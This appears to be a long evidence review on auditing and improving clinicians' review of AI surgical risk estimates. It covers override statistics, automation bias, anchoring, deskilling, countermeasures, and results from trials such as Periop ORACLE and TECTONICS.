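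Chance could easily decide which estimate looks more accurate in an audit of 60 patients. If the reviewers' 8% were exactly right for every patient, three or fewer would still die in 28 of every 100 such audits, and the model's 4% would look more accurate. If the model's 4% were exactly right, the reviewers' estimate would look more accurate in 22 of every 100. The 95% interval around three deaths in 60 runs from 1% to 14%, which includes both estimates.

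The hospital would need roughly 250–300 upward overrides to reliably tell an 8% risk from a 4% risk. At 60 upward overrides per 1,000 patients, that would take 4,000 to 5,000 patients. If reviewers typically raised the risk from 4% to only 6%, the hospital would need about 900 overrides. More common outcomes require fewer overrides. About 140 would be enough to tell a 30% risk of serious complications from a 20% risk, but only if both the model and the reviewers had estimated that risk beforehand.

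In a real audit, every patient has a different pair of estimates, so the analyst calculates the difference in squared error for each patient, averages the differences, and finds an interval for the average by repeatedly resampling the patients. If the interval includes zero, the audit hasn't shown which side was better, but it hasn't shown that they were equally good either.

A Brier score requires a probability, so an override that only changes a patient's risk group can't be scored directly. The hospital could use the death rate of earlier patients in each group, or ask reviewers for a percentage as well. The midpoint of each group would be a poor choice because group D in AIDPRO-CRC runs from 15% to 100%, and its midpoint of 57.5% would be far too high for most patients in it.

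The 80 overrides also include only 4 of the 50 deaths. The other 46 were among the 920 patients whose estimates the reviewers accepted, and some of those estimates may have deserved an override. If the hospital has independent estimates for all 1,000 patients, it can compare them with the model's using all 50 deaths. This comparison can reveal reviewers who wrote 10%, saw the model's 3% and gave up a correct warning, though patients whose two estimates nearly agree add little to it.

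Continuous monitoring gives much faster feedback than surgery does. Noori and colleagues examined 33 alerts about worsening tetanus in one patient at a Vietnamese hospital. Clinicians had confirmed eight as correct. They had dismissed or doubted another five, but the patient entered the most severe stage within six hours of each. The other 20 were false alarms. A surgical patient usually provides only one estimate and one outcome to check.

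### Patients who did not have surgery

An audit of surgical deaths leaves out patients who didn't have the operation, so it misses some of the reviewers' most important overrides. If an anaesthetist raises a patient's estimated risk from 4% to 20% and the team recommends a stent instead of surgery, nobody will find out whether the 20% was right.

A few such patients can change the result. Suppose the reviewers in the example had also raised the risk from 4% to 8% for ten people who then decided against surgery. The surgical records can't show how many of those ten would have died after an operation. If none or one would have, the model's figure would still fit the enlarged group of 70 better, but if two or more would have, the reviewers' figure would fit better.

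The outcomes of the ten patients who didn't have surgery can't fill the gap. A patient's death from cancer four months later wouldn't show that an operation would have killed her within 30 days, nor would another patient's survival show that an operation would have been safe.

The hospital should still keep these patients in the audit, in a separate row, and follow them from the date of the decision. Their survival, symptoms and place of residence help show whether the decision was a good one, but not whether the risk estimate was accurate. The analyst should repeat the comparison under a low and a high assumption about how many would have died, as in the example. If the two assumptions lead to different answers, the analyst should report that the audit is inconclusive.

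AIDPRO-CRC reduces this problem because risk is estimated only after the multidisciplinary team has decided to operate, and surgeons are told not to use the model for that decision. Some of the problem remains because the trial excludes patients whose surgery the team later cancels.

### Warnings that lead to better care

Extra care can make a correct warning look false. Suppose the reviewers are right that the 60 patients have an 8% risk of death with ordinary care, and a night in critical care lowers it to 4%. The expected number of deaths falls from 4.8 to 2.4. The audit results will then usually fit the model's 4% better than the reviewers' 8%, although the override saved lives. A larger audit would make the hospital more confident in the wrong answer.

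Downward overrides can increase deaths, which also biases the audit in the model's favour. If a reviewer lowers an estimate from 10% to 5% and the patient loses her critical care bed as a result, her risk may rise to 7% or 8%. The model's 10% then looks more accurate than it was. So wherever extra care works, comparing outcomes after overrides tends to favour the model, whether the reviewer raised or lowered the estimate.

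The same problem affects a model's high estimates when clinicians accept them. Nikitaras and colleagues summarise a Danish study in which an AI model put colorectal surgery patients into four risk groups, each with a set package of care. Severe complications fell from 28.0% of patients before the change to 19.1% of the 194 patients treated under it. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes may explain part of the difference. But if the packages caused the difference, a tool that had correctly predicted 28% under the old care would now seem to overestimate complications by almost half.

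Even a small change in behaviour after a warning matters. In Bern, doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of the model's alarms for circulatory failure and 60% of randomly chosen comparison times. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, or the doctors may have noticed the same deterioration themselves. A record of what staff did and when can help distinguish between these explanations, but it can't prove which is right.

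For surgery, the record should therefore include the care the patient actually received, because a booked bed may not have been free on the day. The audit can then compare patients with similar estimates who had critical care and those who didn't. That comparison is imperfect, because staff probably find beds first for the patients who worry them most. Looking for problems that critical care staff caught also helps. If a nurse in critical care noticed the woman bleeding at 2 a.m. and she went back to theatre in time, her survival isn't evidence that the anaesthetist's 8% was too high.

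### Blinded case review and pooling

Blinded case review can help with both problems. Two clinicians from another hospital read the patient's notes up to the day of the decision, with the outcome, the model's estimate and the original reviewer's opinion removed. Each then estimates the risk under ordinary care. They can do this as easily for a patient who had a stent as for one who had surgery, and the care the patient later received can't influence them.

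For the woman with the tumour, the two outsiders would see her blood results, her two falls and her questionnaire answers. If they wrote 7% and 9%, that would support the anaesthetist's reasoning but wouldn't prove that 8% was right, because doctors tend to overestimate surgical deaths and the outsiders may do the same. They also can't examine her. The hospital should mix in some patients whose estimates nobody overrode, so that the outsiders can't assume every case was disputed.

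Reviewing notes is slow, so the hospital has to choose which overrides to review. A reasonable selection would be every override after which the patient died, every override that led to a decision against surgery, and a random sample of the rest. The analyst should report the random sample separately, because selecting cases in which the patient died will make high risk estimates look accurate.

Hospitals can pool their data when each has too few overrides to analyse alone. Five hospitals with 1,000 patients each would have about 300 upward overrides in total, enough to distinguish a rate of 8% from one of 4%. They would need to use the same version of the model, the same reason codes and the same definition of death within 30 days. Noori and colleagues propose methods for analysing the hospitals' logs together without sharing pat ​ients' records between them. The analyst should look at each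 hospital separately first, because the effects of excellent reviewers at one and poor reviewers at another could cancel out in the pooled result.

Adding more patients doesn't correct for missing outcomes or for the effects of care. Pooling data across hospitals can still help with the effects of care if the hospitals have different policies. If one hospital books critical care at an estimated risk of 5% and another at 10%, patients with estimates of 5–10% get different care for a reason that has little to do with how they looked in clinic. Comparing these patients gives better evidence than one hospital can, but weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the hospitals will differ in other ways too.

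### What the audit should change

The audit should lead to a decision about the model, the threshold, the training or how a reviewer works. Auditors can usually tell which from the reason codes, often long before there are enough deaths to compare Brier scores.

If 30 of the 60 upward overrides mention falls or lost strength, the model should include a measure of frailty, or the hospital should send such patients for fuller review whatever the model's estimate. If clinicians often choose R3 for the same operation, the owner should check calibration for that operation during regular monitoring. In Bern, doctors complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. The log showed that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour, when a doctor is usually at the bedside anyway. Patients who later deteriorated had about as many of these early alarms as those who stayed stable. The hospital stopped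 sending doctors alarms during that hour.

Sometimes the fault is in when or why the software interrupts people. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about checking a patient's medicines that appeared when doctors opened the task before the pharmacists had finished their part. Another alert, about suicide risk, relied on diagnoses in an old problem list instead of the reason for admission. Telling staff to override these alerts less often would not have fixed either problem. A surgical risk estimate could have a similar timing problem if it appeared before the latest blood results arrived.

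If clinicians accept the estimates but repeatedly choose more care, the threshold is more likely to be the problem. For example, if anaesthetists agree with estimates of 3–5% but still book critical care beds for a third of those patients, the hospital should find out why. It may need a lower threshold, or an intermediate ward for patients who need monitoring but not intensive care. Many A4 codes mean that the hospital lacks beds or staff, which changing the model won't fix.

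Reviewers need training when the records show misunderstandings. Some may be comparing their own one-year estimate with the model's 30-day estimate, or using R1 for facts the model already includes. A high share of blank or one-word explanations is also a warning sign. Clinics can make recording routine, as Pittsburgh's surgical clinics did with a frailty score. According to *The Relationship Between Frailty and Clinical and Patient-Reported Outcomes*, staff there were recording the score for at least 80% of eligible patients within six months. Surgeons there also reported discussions about frailty, but an auditor would have to read some notes to judge the quality of those discussions.

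One reviewer's practice is the hardest thing to judge. If the death rate is 5%, an anaesthetist who makes 12 overrides a year would expect fewer than one death among those patients, so a table ranking colleagues by their Brier scores would mostly reflect luck. It is better to show each reviewer her own estimates and her patients' outcomes, and to have her discuss a few cases with a colleague. Surgeons in one study became much better at ranking patients by risk after they learned the outcomes of their earlier predictions. A pattern across many cases does deserve a conversation, such as when a reviewer always lowers the risk estimate for patients who are keen on surgery.

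Clinicians will stop recording their disagreements with the AI if they think managers will use the records against them. A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Right to Override Act* (2025), would forbid hospitals from punishing clinicians for appropriate overrides. It would also bar hospitals from sharing data on how often an identifiable clinician follows or overrides AI, except when explaining a decision to a patient or in legal proceedings. Hospitals could still review how well the AI performed. They would also need a committee, with at least as many non-managers as managers, to meet every quarter and suggest improvements.

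California nearly adopted a similar protection in 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that the state now requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when they use decision support. But the governor vetoed a separate bill that would have protected clinicians who override it, objecting that the bill would make the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards.

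A hospital can protect reviewers through its own policy without waiting for a law. The policy could let the audit team see a reviewer's name only when it needs to discuss a case with that reviewer, give managers only grouped results, and send suspected negligence through the usual process for any clinical error. The team should audit accepted estimates just as closely, because if it questions only reviewers who override the model, their safest course will be to agree with the model.

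## How review goes wrong

Review of AI risk estimates can fail in six main ways, most of which leave traces in a hospital's audit records.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong estimate | Someone later finds input errors in estimates that reviewers had approved |
| Anchoring on the estimate | Final figures move towards the model's by the same proportion whether its inputs were right or wrong |
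| Rejecting a right estimate | Reasons for overrides name facts that the model already uses |
| Signing without checking | Approvals come seconds apart, and the log shows that nobody opened the patient's record |
| Deferring to a senior colleague | Junior staff's locked estimates often differ from the consultant's, but their final ones never do |
| Losing skill | Clinicians' independent estimates become less accurate over the years |

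Most experiments on these failures tested diagnosis or image reading, so they are indirect evidence about surgical risk. One patient's outcome can rarely prove a risk estimate wrong, so the nearest surgical equivalent to wrong advice is an estimate that comes from a wrong input or a badly calibrated model.

### Accepting a wrong estimate

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states written cases of acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can each cause it, alone or together, and each needs its own treatment. The clinicians chose treatments for three cases without AI and then for six more with it. One of two groups saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for every condition. The researchers chose three of the six AI cases because the AI was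 wrong about at least one condition in each.

For the conditions the AI got wrong, 62% of treatment decisions were correct without AI and 50% with it. With AI, clinicians treated 55% of the conditions that patients did not have, up from 40%, and failed to treat 41% of those they did have, up from 31%. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians, though the study was too small to compare these groups formally.

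Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Every physician had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

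An earlier experiment found an even larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

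The total harm depends on how often the model is wrong, and a hospital would not knowingly use one that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. In a 2026 crossover trial of AI for lung pathology, the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*). Readers adopted its wrong answer and lost accuracy in 12 of those 120 readings, or 0.2% of all readings. A surgical model with a faulty data feed could do much more harm because it would be wrong for many patients at once.

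People may also be more careful in their real jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no sign of it in four. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. But the American and Pakistani clinicians also did familiar work and still followed wrong advice, so a lack of motivation can't fully explain the bias.

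### Anchoring on the estimate

A clinician can reject a wrong estimate and still let it pull her own figure towards it. Researchers measure the pull as the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − own estimate) / (model's estimate − own estimate)

*Stuck on Suggestions* cites a study of GPs estimating patients' cancer risk, which is closer to surgical risk assessment than most of this research. On average, the GPs gave the model's figure a weight of about 0.54, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. People usually give advice a weight of only about 0.3.

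A weight of 0.5 is sensible if the advice is as good as the clinician's own judgement and independent of it. It is too high if the estimate contains an error that she could have found. In the earlier worked example, the invented model gave the 78-year-old woman with the bowel tumour a risk of 1.6% when her creatinine was in the wrong units. An anaesthetist whose own estimate was 8% would end up at:

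8 + 0.5 × (1.6 − 8) = 4.8%

That is just under the hospital's 5% threshold. The woman could lose her critical care bed even though nobody believed the 1.6%.

The 28 pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then two weeks later with AI. In about 7% of assessments, they abandoned a correct answer because of wrong AI advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence in the final figure doesn't show that she has checked it.

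There is some direct evidence of anchoring in surgery, though it doesn't involve AI. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings*, a systematic review, found anchoring in five studies. One analysis of 655 general surgery cases linked it to treatment errors and severe complications, and another of 736 cases to deaths. However, a survey that tried to induce anchoring in 73 surgeons found no significant effect on their decisions. Case analyses may exaggerate the problem, because a reviewer who knows the patient died can easily find a first impression to blame.

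### Rejecting a right estimate

Clinicians can also give a good model too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI alone ranked patients better than 78% of the radiologists did, yet AI assistance did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports a similar finding by the researcher Moehring. The radiologists responded to the AI but gave it too little weight and forgot that it was often using the same information as they were.

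This is consistent with the evidence on anchoring. A weight of 0.5 on the model's estimate is too low when the model is much better than the clinician and too high when the model was given the wrong blood result. The reviewer's main task is to tell these cases apart.

An override is unjustified if, given what the reviewer could have known that day, its reason was false, irrelevant to the risk or already part of the model. "Looks fit" is a weak reason for lowering an estimate, because anaesthetists in the METS study were poor at judging fitness by impression. A good exercise test result that the model didn't include is a much stronger reason.

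### Signing without checking and deferring to seniors

If the model is good, a reviewer who approves its estimates without reading them will usually be right, so the problem may not show up in patients' outcomes for years. A hospital can find it within a week by checking approval times in the software's log. Some cases are simple, so a fast approval doesn't prove carelessness, but five seconds is too short for anyone to check seven things.

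People also defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A risk estimate such as 4% is among the hardest outputs to verify. Unclear ownership of the result, as with CARES-ML in Singapore, makes checking even less likely.

*Entering the AI Era in Surgery* (Guccione, Ismail and Riedel, 2025) provides the best surgical evidence on who feels able to override an AI risk estimate. It reports workshops at a Melbourne cancer centre in which 15 consumers and 19 health professionals, including surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and data analysts, discussed an AI calculator of postoperative risk. Senior clinicians were more confident about overriding the AI. Consumers and professionals both wanted the tool to support clinical judgement and not replace it, and their trust depended on human oversight. The study was small, took place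 at one hospital, and recorded what participants said rather than what they did with real estimates.

Senior clinicians have some reason to be confident, because in most of these experiments wrong advice misled them less than it misled juniors. They also seem to gain less than juniors from good advice. In a study of rare blood diseases, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit (*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*).

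A senior clinician's mistaken opinion can mislead people as easily as a computer's. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a 2021 experiment in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. If a nurse has watched the patient stop halfway up the stairs and the consultant has only read the notes, the nurse's concern deserves more weight than the nurse's grade suggests. The hospital should let the nurse send the case for fuller review without the consultant's permission.

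### Losing skill over time

The evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy and is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which endoscopists found adenomas, polyps that can become cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before they were exposed to AI and 22.4% afterward.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find this. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

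| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced group while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results afterwards were about the same as before (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.79–1.34), though the interval is also consistent with a fall from 31.9% to about 27%. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and most endoscopists used the AI for only one or two hundred procedures, so the trial is weak evidence about the effect of using it for years.

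Clinicians could lose their skill at estimating surgical risk more easily than their skill at finding polyps, because they can stop estimating altogether once a model supplies the figure. One AID-SIM-2 participant expected to question the model less with daily use. A hospital that keeps clinicians' independent estimates can check each year whether those estimates still rank patients by risk of death and complications as well as before.

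### When a reviewer adds accuracy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from several fields that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. An automated update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), covers generative AI and almost entirely different studies. Both report results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

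| People with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the combination of people and AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (+0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

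In one set of experiments, for example, the AI was 73% accurate both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were 81% accurate at identifying birds, and this rose to 90% with the AI. Their accuracy at spotting fake reviews rose from 55% to 69% with the AI, which was still lower than the AI's accuracy alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

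These averages come from very different tasks, and in most of the experiments a person saw the AI's answer and then decided. The 2026 update also excludes simple predictive models, which include many surgical tools. AI agents did most of the update's screening and data extraction.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. Human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when participants got this feedback (+0.12) and slightly worse when they did not (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. Results were clearly worse when participants got explanations without feedback (−0.31). None of the studies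 varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain these results.

They also point out that a statistical combination of independent human and AI judgements often outperforms either alone. The formula that combines SORT with clinical judgement is a surgical example, and with it the clinician doesn't have to decide how much to trust the calculator for each patient.

Review becomes harder to justify as models improve, because the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more sound estimates to spoil. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 estimates contain a serious error. A reviewer who corrects 60% of these fixes 30 estimates, but if she also spoils 4% of the 950 sound ones, she adds 38 new errors and leaves the hospital worse off. If a better model makes only 20 serious errors, she fixes 12, so she has to spoil fewer than 12 of the 980 sound estimates, or about 1.2%, for her review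 to help. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they aren't.

A reviewer is therefore most likely to make an estimate more accurate when she has information missing from the model's inputs, such as the woman's falls, or can check an input against its source, and least likely to when she rereads the same record and adjusts the figure by intuition.

### Which countermeasures work

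Asking clinicians to make their own estimate before seeing the AI's is the most popular remedy, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is weak. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered first did no better overall than those who used the AI from the start. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* reproduces the abstract of an analysis of 52 clinical studies, in which clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI output together than when they judged the case first.

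The stronger argument for having clinicians estimate risk before they see the AI's output is that it reveals other failures. Everett and colleagues found that scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after clinicians saw the AI's output. They could measure this only because the clinicians had already written down an answer. Independent estimates are also needed to combine judgements by formula and to notice a loss of skill.

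There is better evidence for showing uncertainty. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians trained in using AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test. Beside each recommendation, this group saw a traffic light and an accuracy rating, which the researchers calculated using three other language models. The group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4–13.9), but the trial can't show which part of the display helped.

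A warning is useful only if it tends to appear when the model is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI systems that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence tracked their mistakes. People using the systems with better tracking were more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgement. For a surgical model, a warning that the haemoglobin result is missing or eight weeks old is probably more useful than a general confidence score, because the reviewer can act on it.

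Hiding doubtful estimates can lead clinicians to undertreat. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, whenever the model's score was wrong, the second group instead saw a message that the model was deferring to them. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, which no hospital could do. The group's accuracy was 55%, between the 50% with wrong scores and the 62% without AI. They overtreated about as often as without AI (41% against 40%), but they failed to treat 42% of the conditions that patients had, compared with 31% without AI. They may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. A surgical system that can't produce a reliable estimate should therefore display "risk not calculated, assess in full", and never leave a blank that staff could take for low risk.

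None of the trials described here tested whether requiring reasons makes reviewers more accurate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, which is modest, indirect support for requiring them. But if only overrides need a reason, accepting the estimate becomes the quickest way to finish. The software could also require a sentence on a random tenth of accepted estimates, stating, for example, which input the reviewer checked and against what.

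Test cases with known errors give reviewers the quick feedback that surgery rarely provides. Berger and colleagues' findings make this approach promising but don't prove that it works. A hospital could give each reviewer 20 past cases in a training system, four of them containing a wrong unit or an outdated blood result, and show the answers straight afterwards. The other 16 should be free of errors, so that the test also identifies reviewers who reject everything. Planted errors must stay out of live records, where somebody might act on them.

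Four errors are too few to grade one reviewer. A reviewer who finds three of them could have a true detection rate from about 20% to 99%. Twenty reviewers together would face 80 errors, enough to show, for instance, that most of them miss wrong creatinine units and that the software should check units itself.

The evidence for protecting review time comes mainly from the pathology experiment, in which people relied on the AI more when they had to hurry. Other research on time pressure has conflicting results. The practical argument is stronger, because opening the source of a blood result takes longer than clicking "approve".

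Few hospitals can give every patient that much time, so they will have to limit review to some patients. Pranav Rajpurkar, who described the X-ray study at the transplant symposium, proposes letting AI handle the cases it is confident about and showing clinicians its output only when they are unsure. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI also did better when they divided the work, though this finding comes from comparing different studies. For surgical risk, software could check units, dates and missing values for everyone, while clinicians assess function, frailty and the patient's wishes.

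Suppose a hospital has 100 patients a week and 200 minutes for review. It can spend two minutes on each patient or ten minutes on 20 of them. The second plan is better if the hospital chooses the 20 well. Fifteen could be patients who are near a threshold, whose operation is in doubt, or whom a nurse or doctor is worried about. The other five should be a random sample of the rest, because a confident estimate can be badly wrong. The 1.6% estimate was, and no rule based on the model's output would have selected that patient.

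## Whether human review improves decisions and outcomes

Studies of AI risk estimates in surgery address four separate questions, and each needs its own comparison.

| Question | Comparison that answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the AI improve clinicians' predictions? | Clinicians who see the model's estimate against clinicians who don't |
| Do clinicians improve the AI's predictions? | Estimates after review against the model's own, for the same patients |
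| Do decisions change? | The care teams choose with the estimate or the review against the care they choose without it |
| Do patients do better? | Outcomes of similar patients treated with and without it, preferably in randomised groups |

A more accurate risk estimate may not change the decision. Suppose the anaesthetist used the model's output to revise the estimate for the 78-year-old woman with the bowel tumour from 8% to a more accurate 6%. The anaesthetist would still book a critical care bed, because both figures are above the hospital's 5% threshold.

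The randomised evidence so far is mostly about the first and last questions. None of the studies described here compares the outcomes of patients treated according to a model's estimate alone with the outcomes of patients treated after a clinician reviewed the same model's estimate.

### Whether a model improves clinicians' predictions

The main test is Periop ORACLE, a randomised trial at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, reported in *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024). Eighty-nine anaesthetists and nurse anaesthetists read the records of 5,071 adults having surgery and predicted each patient's risk of death within 30 days and of acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) within seven days. In a random half of the reviews, they also saw a machine-learning model's predictions.

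| Outcome | AUROC with the model | AUROC without | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.013 (−0.070 to 0.097) |
| Kidney injury | 0.734 | 0.688 | 0.046 (−0.003 to 0.091) |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the trial's published conclusion that the model did not improve clinicians' performance is slightly stronger than the data allow. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) had set 0.07 as the smallest difference that would matter, and both intervals include it. The result for death is especially imprecise because only 98 patients died. A small gain in predicting kidney injury is quite plausible.

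The clinicians worked in a remote monitoring room and read each record early in the operation. The display showed a percentage for each outcome and the facts that contributed most to it. The clinicians chose one of five labels, from "very low risk" to "very high risk". The analysis used only the order of these labels, so it couldn't detect whether a clinician overestimated everyone's risk or whether the model corrected that tendency.

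Clinicians agreed more closely with the model when they had the display. Weighted kappa was 0.75 with the display and 0.62 without it for death, and 0.79 and 0.54 respectively for kidney injury. Rohatgi and Mathur (2026), in *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, attribute the trial's result to clinicians anchoring on their own predictions. That may be part of the explanation, but the kappas show that the display still moved clinicians towards the model. The trial can't show how far each clinician moved, because those in the assisted group didn't have to record an estimate before opening the display.

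A systematic review of 14 prospective studies, led by Sharifzadeh, reports that randomised trials "showed improved clinician agreement", with kappa rising by 0.13 to 0.25. Those are the same two increases found in ORACLE, where clinicians agreed more with the model but their predictions did not become reliably more accurate. Because these figures measure agreement with the model, they don't support the review's conclusion that AI enhances preoperative decision-making. The review also notes that effects on patients' outcomes remain understudied.

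ORACLE's clinicians read patient records remotely, and the model had used much of the same information. An anaesthetist who has met the patient might combine the model's estimate with her own knowledge more successfully than they did, or she might need the model less.

Two smaller studies had more favourable results. Kingwell (2020), in *Predicting Complications After Spinal Surgery*, asked spinal surgeons to predict whether patients in 30 written cases had a complication, first unaided and then with a model's yes-or-no prediction. Accuracy rose from 49.1%, about what random guessing would achieve, to 54.8%, or from about 15 correct cases to 16. No comparison group repeated the exercise without the model, so practice may explain some of the gain.

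Yes-or-no scoring is also a poor test of risk judgement. A surgeon who correctly puts a patient's risk at 30% would answer "no complication" and be marked wrong for three in ten such patients. The database behind the cases didn't record some complications specific to spinal surgery, such as a tear in the membrane around the spinal cord, so a surgeon who correctly predicted one could have been marked wrong.

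In the other study, anaesthetists predicted which patients would have low blood pressure in the recovery room. On 192 cases, their AUROC rose from 0.67 (95% interval 0.60–0.73) to 0.74 (0.68–0.79) when they saw a model's predictions and the patients' risk factors. Low blood pressure soon after surgery is a much narrower outcome than death within 30 days, so the gain may not extend to predictions of death.

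### Whether clinicians improve a model's predictions

In ORACLE, clinicians who could see the models' predictions reached an AUROC of 0.793 for death and 0.734 for kidney injury. When the researchers tested the models on 16,891 earlier patients at the same hospital, the AUROCs were 0.91 and 0.90. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the hospital would have ranked its patients' risk more accurately by using the models alone.

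The comparison isn't fair because the clinicians and the model assessed different patients. Staff in the monitoring room chose which cases to review and picked fewer minor operations. A group with many very safe operations is easier to rank, which raises the AUROC. The clinicians also had only five labels, while the model could give any percentage. Two patients with the same label count as a tie, which earns half a point even if the clinician thought one was at slightly higher risk. A fair test would score the model on the trial's own 5,071 patients, with its estimates grouped into five levels.

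Ren, Loftus and colleagues (2022) compared a model directly with surgeons in *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, a study covering 74,417 operations. The model matched the surgeons' accuracy. This doesn't show whether a surgeon's review would improve the model's estimates, because that depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Review adds nothing if both miss the same patients, but they could do better together if, for example, the surgeon notices frailty and the model detects failing kidneys.

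In the SORT study, adding clinicians' judgement to the calculator's estimate improved the ranking of patients by risk. This is the best evidence that reviewers can improve the estimates, although a formula, rather than a reviewer, combined the two.

### Whether decisions change

Better predictions help patients only if somebody acts on them. ORACLE measured predictions but not the care that followed, and Kingwell deliberately excluded surgeons' decisions. Tumour boards have occasionally changed a treatment recommendation after seeing a language model's output.

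TECTONICS, the larger trial that included ORACLE, provides some evidence from the operating theatre. The hospital set up an "Anesthesiology Control Tower", the remote room where ORACLE's clinicians worked. Staff there could see live patient data, automatic alerts and the machine-learning predictions. They reviewed anaesthetic plans and sent advice to colleagues in theatre, who could choose whether to follow it.

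Researchers checked a random sample of the cases in which the tower had contacted theatre. Theatre staff had followed the recommendation in 51% of them and could not have acted on it in about three in ten, so they followed roughly three-quarters of the advice they could use. Much of the advice concerned routine tasks and hospital protocols, however, so following it didn't necessarily mean changing a plan because of the patient's risk.

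### Whether patients do better: TECTONICS

*Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which software randomly assigned a hospital's operating rooms each day to telemedicine support or usual care. The results cover 35,302 patients in the support group and 36,625 in the usual care group.

| Outcome | Tower support | Usual care | Relative risk (95% interval) |
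|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.01 (0.87–1.16) |
| Respiratory failure | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.98 (0.88–1.09) |
| Acute kidney injury | 7.0% | 7.1% | 0.99 (0.92–1.06) |
| Delirium in intensive care | 32.6% | 32.1% | 1.02 (0.94–1.10) |

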